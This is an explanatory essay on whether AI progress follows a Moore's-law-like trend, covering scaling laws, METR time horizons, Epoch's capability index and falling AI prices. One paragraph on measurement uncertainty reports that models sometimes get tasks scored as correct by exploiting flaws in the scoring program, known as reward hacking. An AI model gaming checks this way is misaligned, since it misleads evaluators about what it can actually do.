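The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have misread the scaling laws as good news, when the laws describe improvement that is very predictable but very inefficient. Their charts show straight lines sloping down, but both axes are logarithmic. In Kaplan's compute chart, the loss falls from about 6 to 3 as compute increases a millionfold. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much compute, which means the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. He notes that such powers are rarely higher than 3 in computer science, and that a problem whose resource requirements grew as the 20th power would rarely count as tractable.

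He sees the same pattern in finished products. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was visibly better than the last, but people would normally expect 70 times the resources to bring some improvement. He thinks better algorithms don't change the pattern, because they cut the compute needed for a given loss, but the next improvement still needs a large multiple of the compute used for the last one.

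Ord's arithmetic is right for Kaplan's formula, but halving the loss is a strange target when part of the loss is irreducible. Under either version of the Chinchilla formula, a model with a loss of 3 can never reach 1.5. It makes more sense to measure how quickly the excess loss, the part above $E$, shrinks. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* gives an exponent of 0.178 for the excess loss, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute. Returns still diminish, because each further halving takes another factor of 50, but that is much more affordable than a factor of a million.

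Small falls in loss can come with large gains in ability. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was about 4 per cent lower than Gopher's. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that even this gap may be overstated, because Chinchilla was trained on more text, which was more likely to include the test material. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0, with about a fifth fewer wrong answers. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

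Such a difference is possible because the loss is an average over every token, including the many that any competent model predicts easily. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a calculation, and the probability a model gives to the correct token in those cases rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The model has practically learned to do the calculation, yet its average loss falls by only $\ln 9 / 1000$, or about 0.002. The 0.022 reduction still available from more text could therefore include several new skills, or come entirely from slightly better guesses about names and punctuation.

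Ord accepts much of this reply. He writes that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures, and that companies may sensibly keep paying if each model earns enough to fund the next. His paradox is a good argument against calling the scaling laws efficient, but it doesn't show that further scaling would waste money, because that depends on the value of the abilities gained.

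### From lower loss to useful skills

Researchers cannot tell from a lower loss which skills a model will gain. Chinchilla outscored Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, with 67 per cent to Gopher's 49 in conceptual physics. But it scored only 32 per cent to Gopher's 37 in college mathematics, and it also did slightly worse in formal logic. Kaplan's team had warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies produced it.

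In 2024 some sceptics argued from this gap that scaling might be nearly over. They pointed out that scaling laws describe only how well models predict text, and that no comparable law guarantees new abilities will keep appearing. If models can do only the tasks represented in their training data, more data will stop helping once it adds no new tasks. A trend can also flatten without warning, as processor clock speeds did in the 2000s. The sceptics thought scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be finished, and they saw virtually no chance that it alone would produce artificial general intelligence.

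The distinction between loss and ability still stands, but later results have weakened the case for an early plateau. The sceptics had cited poor scores on benchmarks of unfamiliar tasks as evidence that models can't go beyond their training data, and models have since scored far better on them. This improvement doesn't refute the claim about scaling alone, because developers did much more in those years than pre-train larger models. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that many researchers credit recent gains in reasoning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while others dispute how much it contributed.

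### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers usually measure progress by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve described this rate better than a power law. With $R_0$ as the starting pass rate and $R_{\max}$ as the ceiling,

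$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

where $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half the gain has arrived and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. Take a model that starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60, and let $s$ be 1. It reaches 40 per cent at $C_{\text{mid}}$, about 56 per cent with ten times as much compute and just under 60 with a hundred times as much. Any pass rate has to level off by 100 per cent, so the existence of a ceiling is no surprise. The important finding is that the ceiling can be lower than that, and that some training choices raise it while others only help the model approach it sooner.

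The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this work took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. In one comparison, a larger model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute matched and then passed an 8-billion-parameter model. The size of the underlying model therefore still matters in reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree on the shape of the curve. Some use a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which would eventually pass 100 per cent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs stop long before the levelling-off appears, and both formulas fit its results almost perfectly. Its predictions were highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. That range is very short compared with the eight orders of magnitude behind Kaplan's curve, so these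 formulas can guide the rest of a training run but can't support a forecast for the next decade.

Developers can also use more inference-time compute, usually by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. In 2024, OpenAI published a chart of its o1 model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as training or inference-time compute increased on a logarithmic scale. Ord reads this as another case of steeply diminishing returns, since each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

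The benefit of more inference-time compute depends on how good the model already is. Suppose it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. Ten attempts raise a 10 per cent chance to 65 per cent, but they raise a one-in-ten-thousand chance only to one in a thousand. A model that already succeeds 99 per cent of the time has almost nothing to gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same three cases and concludes that a single exponent for inference-time compute is less stable than separate ones for each task, checker and method. The same model can gain a lot in competition mathematics and nothing on simple factual questions.

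This resembles chipmakers' move to multiple cores, which help only when a programmer can divide the work, just as extra attempts help only when the model has some chance of success. But chipmakers had to make that move because of heat, while the pre-training studies show no such limit, only returns that diminished from the start. Two cores can also do nearly twice the work on a task that divides well, whereas o1's compute had to be multiplied for each further step in accuracy.

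Inference-time compute also differs from extra processor cores in how it is paid for. A buyer pays for the cores once, apart from the electricity, and a developer can spread the cost of training over every later use of a model. But *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* points out that inference-time compute adds a cost to each query. Better answers obtained this way stay expensive until computation gets cheaper or a better-trained model needs less of it.

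## Has the capability of language models doubled on a regular schedule?

Researchers can't tell from a model's loss which tasks it can do, so they have to measure capability directly to look for a Moore's law of capability. Two measures cover enough years to test for one. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a stated success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but its doubling time depends heavily on which years are included. The index has risen roughly linearly since 2024.

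### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

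The model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon.

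A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works unattended. On tasks it can do, the model is usually several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

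### One series with three doubling times

Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. These are some of the results, with METR's 95 per cent ranges:

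| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

METR fitted exponential trends to three periods. The next table extends each trend by two years from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours.

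| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, the three projections are for tasks of less than two weeks, six weeks and forty weeks. The slowest and fastest projections differ 23-fold. Confusing Moore's one-year doubling with his two-year doubling would produce a twofold error over the same period.

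The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. Since 2023, it was 165 days with the old set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better and that the slight change in what it measures is worth accepting. Transistor counts for older chips, by contrast, did not have to be revised when new chips came out.

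Growth may not have sped up as much in 2024 as the shortest doubling time suggests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models made most of the easier gain in 2024, when the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about 40 minutes for o1.

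This can't explain all of the faster growth. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, a span entirely above the easy stretch, the horizon rose 5.3-fold in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. That figure is rough because it relies on only two models whose horizon estimates have wide ranges, but it still implies much faster growth than the seven-month trend.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

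A single benchmark may give useful comparisons for only a year or two, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. Epoch gets around this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78 per cent on a mock school mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. With enough of these overlaps, a program can work out how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time.

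Epoch AI uses a formula from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope, $\alpha_b$, determines how quickly scores change around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

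*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that the fit uses no dates and no information about compute. Any regular trend over time is therefore a finding rather than an assumption. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch places every other model relative to those two. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

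The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. A later estimate puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch tested the change more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress, including the index and METR's time horizons. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked how well the curve predicted later ones, then added another model and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up, and the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the others. Several curves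 that keep getting steeper also did well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. One of the eight candidates reaches infinity on a particular date, so forecasts can depend heavily on which curve is chosen.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML results, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also notes that the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress in other fields may not have sped up in the same way.

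### A straight line on one scale and an exponential curve on the other

Epoch's index rises steadily while METR's time horizon doubles every few months, but the two measures agree closely on the same models. The technologist Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). At 14 points a year, the index's rise is equivalent to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR's own doubling time since 2023 is 131 days.

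The algebra shows why. Suppose Epoch reported a model's "strength", $S = e^{C}$, instead of $C$, and treated each benchmark in the same way with $B = e^{D}$. The formula for the expected score would become

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+(B/S)^{\alpha}}$$

which has the same form as METR's curve, with $B$ in place of the human time and $S$ in place of the horizon. Every predicted score stays the same, but capability now grows exponentially. No benchmark result could show that $C$ is the right scale and $S$ the wrong one.

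Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, finds the same pattern in METR's data. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen in roughly straight lines, and each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady progress through harder tasks looks exponential when tasks are measured by the hours people need.

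He also points out that treating hours as units of capability has an awkward result. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, after a correction METR made in March 2026, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. In minutes, the gain of 426 between them would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and few people would describe the history of AI that way. One can reply that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may well be about twice as useful. That is a reasonable definition of economic value, but it doesn't follow from the time-horizon data.

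Engineers can count transistors and add them up, but the task lengths METR uses to measure models don't add in the same way. Two chips with 1,000 transistors each have 2,000 between them, while two models that can each do a one-hour task can't necessarily do a two-hour task together. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

Lewis thinks the choice of tests may also have produced part of the acceleration in 2024. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while its longer ones require many steps in a row. If a model completes each step with probability $q$, it completes 50 steps with probability $q^{50}$. Raising $q$ from 0.95 to 0.97 makes little difference on a single step but raises the chance of finishing all 50 from 8 to 22 per cent. Models that improve at a constant rate would therefore appear to speed up when they reach the longer tasks.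 Epoch's index could have a similar flaw, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. Lewis calls this far from conclusive. If he is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears, because both switched to tests that suit reasoning models at about the time those models appeared.

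### Half the time is not reliably

A 50 per cent success rate would be too low for most employers. METR also publishes horizons at 80 per cent success, which are considerably shorter. In METR's formula, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and $\alpha = 1$ has an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of just under ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It replies to the objection that 50 per cent is too low by pointing out that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

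Data from real work cast doubt on that reply. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) complete its researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these rates at the midpoints of the two ranges gives the following horizons.

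| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

A curve through two points gives only a crude estimate, and the 80 per cent figures extrapolate it to tasks much shorter than those in the data. The 50 per cent horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks, but by this estimate they still failed one in five tasks that take a person a quarter of an hour.

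Naam gets the same 16 minutes for OpenAI with a different method, which allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Extending METR's trend with Epoch's index gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and he concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He is right about the gap at 80 per cent success. But 80 per cent is hard to reach in an office where some requests make no sense, even after correcting for them, and the 50 per cent figures from the same company are much closer to METR's trend.

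### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. These results support a general trend, but no single horizon can describe AI as a whole. The data for many of the added fields were less reliable than the data for software.

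Each task also has clear instructions, stands alone and has an answer that a program can score. Nathan Witkin calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic in *Against the METR graph*, and METR agrees that models do worse on messier tasks. Models also perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Witkin also objects that the human timings come from a small and unrepresentative group. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questions whether human time is a sensible measure of difficulty (*The latest AI scaling graph*). For example, METR records a human time of almost 24 hours for writing code that processes payments without duplicates across time zones and currencies. Someone who already knew the payment system would presumably need less. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks from METR's own code.

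If people who know the work are always ten times as fast, every horizon shrinks tenfold and the doubling time stays the same. The trend then reaches any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, or about 14 months at the post-2023 rate. An error that changes with the length of the task would be more serious, because the doubling time would be wrong as well. Tasks of eight hours or more matter most for the newest models, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 in *Time Horizon 1.1* and relied on estimates for the rest.

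The scores are also uncertain because a model can sometimes get a task marked as correct by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people review them before changing any scores. Lewis's figure of 6 percentage points per doubling implies that reclassifying 6% of a model's results from success to failure would roughly halve its horizon.

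### Yardsticks that run out

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. METR's tasks saturated too, even though METR doubled the number of long ones in January 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that a month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

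An index that links many benchmarks stays useful longer than a single benchmark, but only if people keep writing harder tests. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, so it would have to leave out a model that scored above 90 per cent on every available test.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer ones and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and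 the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch's suspicion that the fast trend holds mainly for work that a program can check.

The rate may be changing again, at least at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After studying AI research there for eleven weeks, METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at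 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam adds that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals.

### Can anyone plan with these trends?

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart to Moore's law and describes investors studying it for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. It also describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, partly in the hope of keeping the trend going. To that extent, the chart gives the industry a shared expectation, as Moore's law did. But chipmakers and their suppliers could also use Moore's law to set dates for each new generation of chips.

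Neither METR's time horizon nor Epoch's index is stable enough to establish a regular doubling schedule. METR has had to replace its tasks twice in under two years, and each new set can change the trend, whereas Moore's successors could keep counting components for decades. The length of the record is a lesser problem, since Moore made his 1965 forecast from five points. METR's horizon doubled nearly eight times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, close to the nine doublings that followed Moore's forecast. Epoch's index covers a wider range of skills and has risen steadily since late 2024, but two years is a short record, and its points have no meaning outside the index.

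The evidence suggests that, if the trend continues, the best models will complete considerably longer software tasks a year from now, provided that the tasks are well specified and a program can check the result. The tasks would be 3.6 times as long based on the trend since 2019, or 17 times as long based on the trend since 2024.

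## Is AI getting cheaper the way transistors did?

Moore's 1965 paper was about cost, so the price of AI is the closest test of the comparison. He expected the cost of making a component to fall tenfold in five years, or about 1.6-fold a year. By most estimates, the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls faster, by about 1.7-fold to 19-fold a year, and one study found several hundredfold a year for some tasks. The best models, however, have become more expensive to train and run.

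### The price of a fixed ability

Companies charge for language models by the token, so early estimates tracked the price per token. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index for the price of matching GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports price drops of tenfold or more for equivalent performance between April 2023 and March 2025.

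Price per token is misleading when models use very different numbers of tokens. A simple chatbot answer takes 50 to 500 tokens, while an agent's multi-step task can take more than a million, according to Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It's more expensive than ever*. If a new model charges half as much per token but uses ten times as many, each answer costs five times as much.

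Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted

$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

where $s$ is the model's score as a fraction and $t$ is the date in years. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mock mathematics competition. The margins of error are wide (2.4 to 11.5 and 5.3 to 25.9), and a programming benchmark had too few models to rule out no fall at all.

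Gundlach and colleagues also separated the causes of the falling prices. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, so sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run. Prices for these models fell more slowly than prices for all models, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to competition reducing profit margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remainder to better algorithms. The factors in each column multiply to give the total.

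| Cause of the yearly price fall | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Narrower profit margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Epoch AI's newest estimate is higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, counting the tokens each model used. That cost fell 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach a certain score on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

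The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it, until rivals catch up. Epoch AI did not test this explanation, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, but it fits Gundlach and colleagues' view that competition caused a large share of the fall in cost for mathematics.

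Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured posted prices across the market instead of following the cheapest model. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate $\theta$ for each model, then fitted

$$\ln p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

where $p$ is the price per token and $\delta_t$ is the general price level in month $t$ after allowing for capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, this level fell by about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, with a range of 10 to 59 per cent. That is almost exactly the rate Moore forecast for components. Sellers cut the prices of existing models by only about 7 per cent a year, so nearly all the improvement came when new, more capable models arrived at similar prices. Half the total change came in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

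These results can differ so much because the lowest price can fall much faster than the typical price. Suppose ten equally good models each cost $2 per task, and one seller cuts its price to 20 cents. The lowest price has fallen tenfold, but the geometric average has fallen by only about a fifth. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest equally good model sees prices fall at something like Epoch's rate, while one who stays with the same model saves almost nothing.

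That is only part of the explanation, because the cheapest prices in Zhu's data also fell slowly, by 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year depending on the level of capability. The fastest part of the decline may have been over by the time Zhu's data begin, which is later than Epoch's, because models at those levels were already on sale. Epoch's method also counts a reduction in the tokens a model needs as a cost saving. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task too, but could not tell whether it had fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs. The per-task result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 13-fold figure.

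All these estimates use prices, whereas Moore forecast manufacturing cost. Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may make AI prices very different from the cost of providing the service. A company that sells at a loss to win customers makes AI look cheaper even if the technology hasn't improved.

Roodman and Bye say AI prices are falling six times as fast as the price of computing did between 1940 and 2001, when computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year. The ratio compares the logarithms of the yearly factors, 13 for AI and 1.51 for computing ($\ln 13 / \ln 1.51 \approx 6$). Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the computing data stop in 2001 and that Epoch extrapolated the AI trend before 2023. Epoch also has only three years of detailed AI prices, while computing kept its pace for sixty years.

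### The densing law

A smaller model that performs as well as a larger one is cheaper to run, because each token takes about two operations per parameter. Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University turned this into a trend over time in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the model's actual number of parameters and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number, meaning the size at which a model from a reference family would perform equally well. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), and later work uses 3.5 months. At the slower rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall 11-fold a year.

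This is much faster than the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. One likely reason is that density doesn't account for the length of the answer. If a small model reasons for ten times as long to match a large one, its density rises, but each answer may cost as much as before.

The choice of benchmark matters even more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on factual questions. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, newer models of the same size would have gained about $0.149 \times \log_{10} 2 / 3.5$, or 1.3 percentage points a month. They gained 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Small models have become better at reasoning and language without storing more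 facts per parameter, so the densing law can't hold for every kind of ability.

Contamination could also inflate density. If a model's training text contains benchmark questions, its score rises and the formula equates it with a larger model than it should. *Densing Law of LLMs* uses popular benchmarks, which are the most likely to leak. Zhu found signs consistent with contamination in six of the nine benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the price index it cut the yearly price fall from 59 to 32 per cent. Density also depends on how far apart models are, not just their order, so a correct ranking isn't enough to make the doubling time reliable.

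Developers also improve small models by distillation, which trains them on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Capability density counts the small model's parameters but not the compute used to train its teacher. Part of the trend may therefore measure how quickly developers can transfer abilities from large models to small ones, which would slow if nobody built better teachers. Xiao and colleagues expect the law to last for "a considerable period" because of the great potential of language models. This is a much weaker basis for a forecast than Dennard's rules gave chipmakers.

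### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given level of performance. The term covers better training data and distillation as well as better model designs. Researchers usually estimate it from what hardware and spending leave unexplained. In the simplest version, a model's capability depends on

$$a \ln\big(C \cdot A(t)\big) + b$$

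where $C$ is its training compute, $A(t)$ is the efficiency of the methods available at date $t$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If this year's model matches last year's with a third of the compute, $A$ has tripled.

It is hard to tell when two models from different years are equally capable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used their combined capability scale to make this comparison. They found faster algorithmic progress than earlier studies had, though their results were broadly consistent with those studies. An error in the spacing of the scale would carry over into their estimate, as it does in Zhu's index.

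The estimate also depends on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues found a hardware-adjusted gain of 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond among the open-weight models that offered the best value. Among all open-weight models, they found no detectable progress, with a yearly factor of 0.85 and a range of 0.43 to 1.7. They suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed, so a model can look inefficient on one test without being badly designed.

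Efficiency gains can also depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss threshold of 3.4 and 29 times less to reach 2.5. To see why, write the excess loss as $a_1 C^{-k_1}$ for the old design and $a_2 C^{-k_2}$ for the new one. The ratio of the compute each needs to reach an excess loss of $\ell$ is

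$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} \propto \ell^{-(1/k_1 - 1/k_2)}.$$

If the new design has the steeper curve ($k_2 > k_1$), its advantage grows as developers aim for a lower loss. Two studies can therefore report very different figures for the same invention if they measure it at different scales.

Some other changes, including a better method of adjusting the parameters, gave about the same gain at every scale tested. But where the gain grows with scale, algorithmic progress depends partly on spending. A forecast that holds compute constant but assumes the historical rate of algorithmic progress continues would then be too optimistic.

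### The best models cost more to run

In Moore's account, each year the cheapest components were on more complex chips than the year before, so lower cost and greater complexity came together. In AI, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. It rose because the best models used many more tokens, even though each token was getting cheaper. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the total cost rises tenfold.

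Prices in September 2026 followed the same pattern. In tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task, up from $3.14 for its predecessor, even though Anthropic had cut one of its charges by 75 per cent (Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026)). Mid-priced models had about 90 per cent of the capability for a sixth of the cost.

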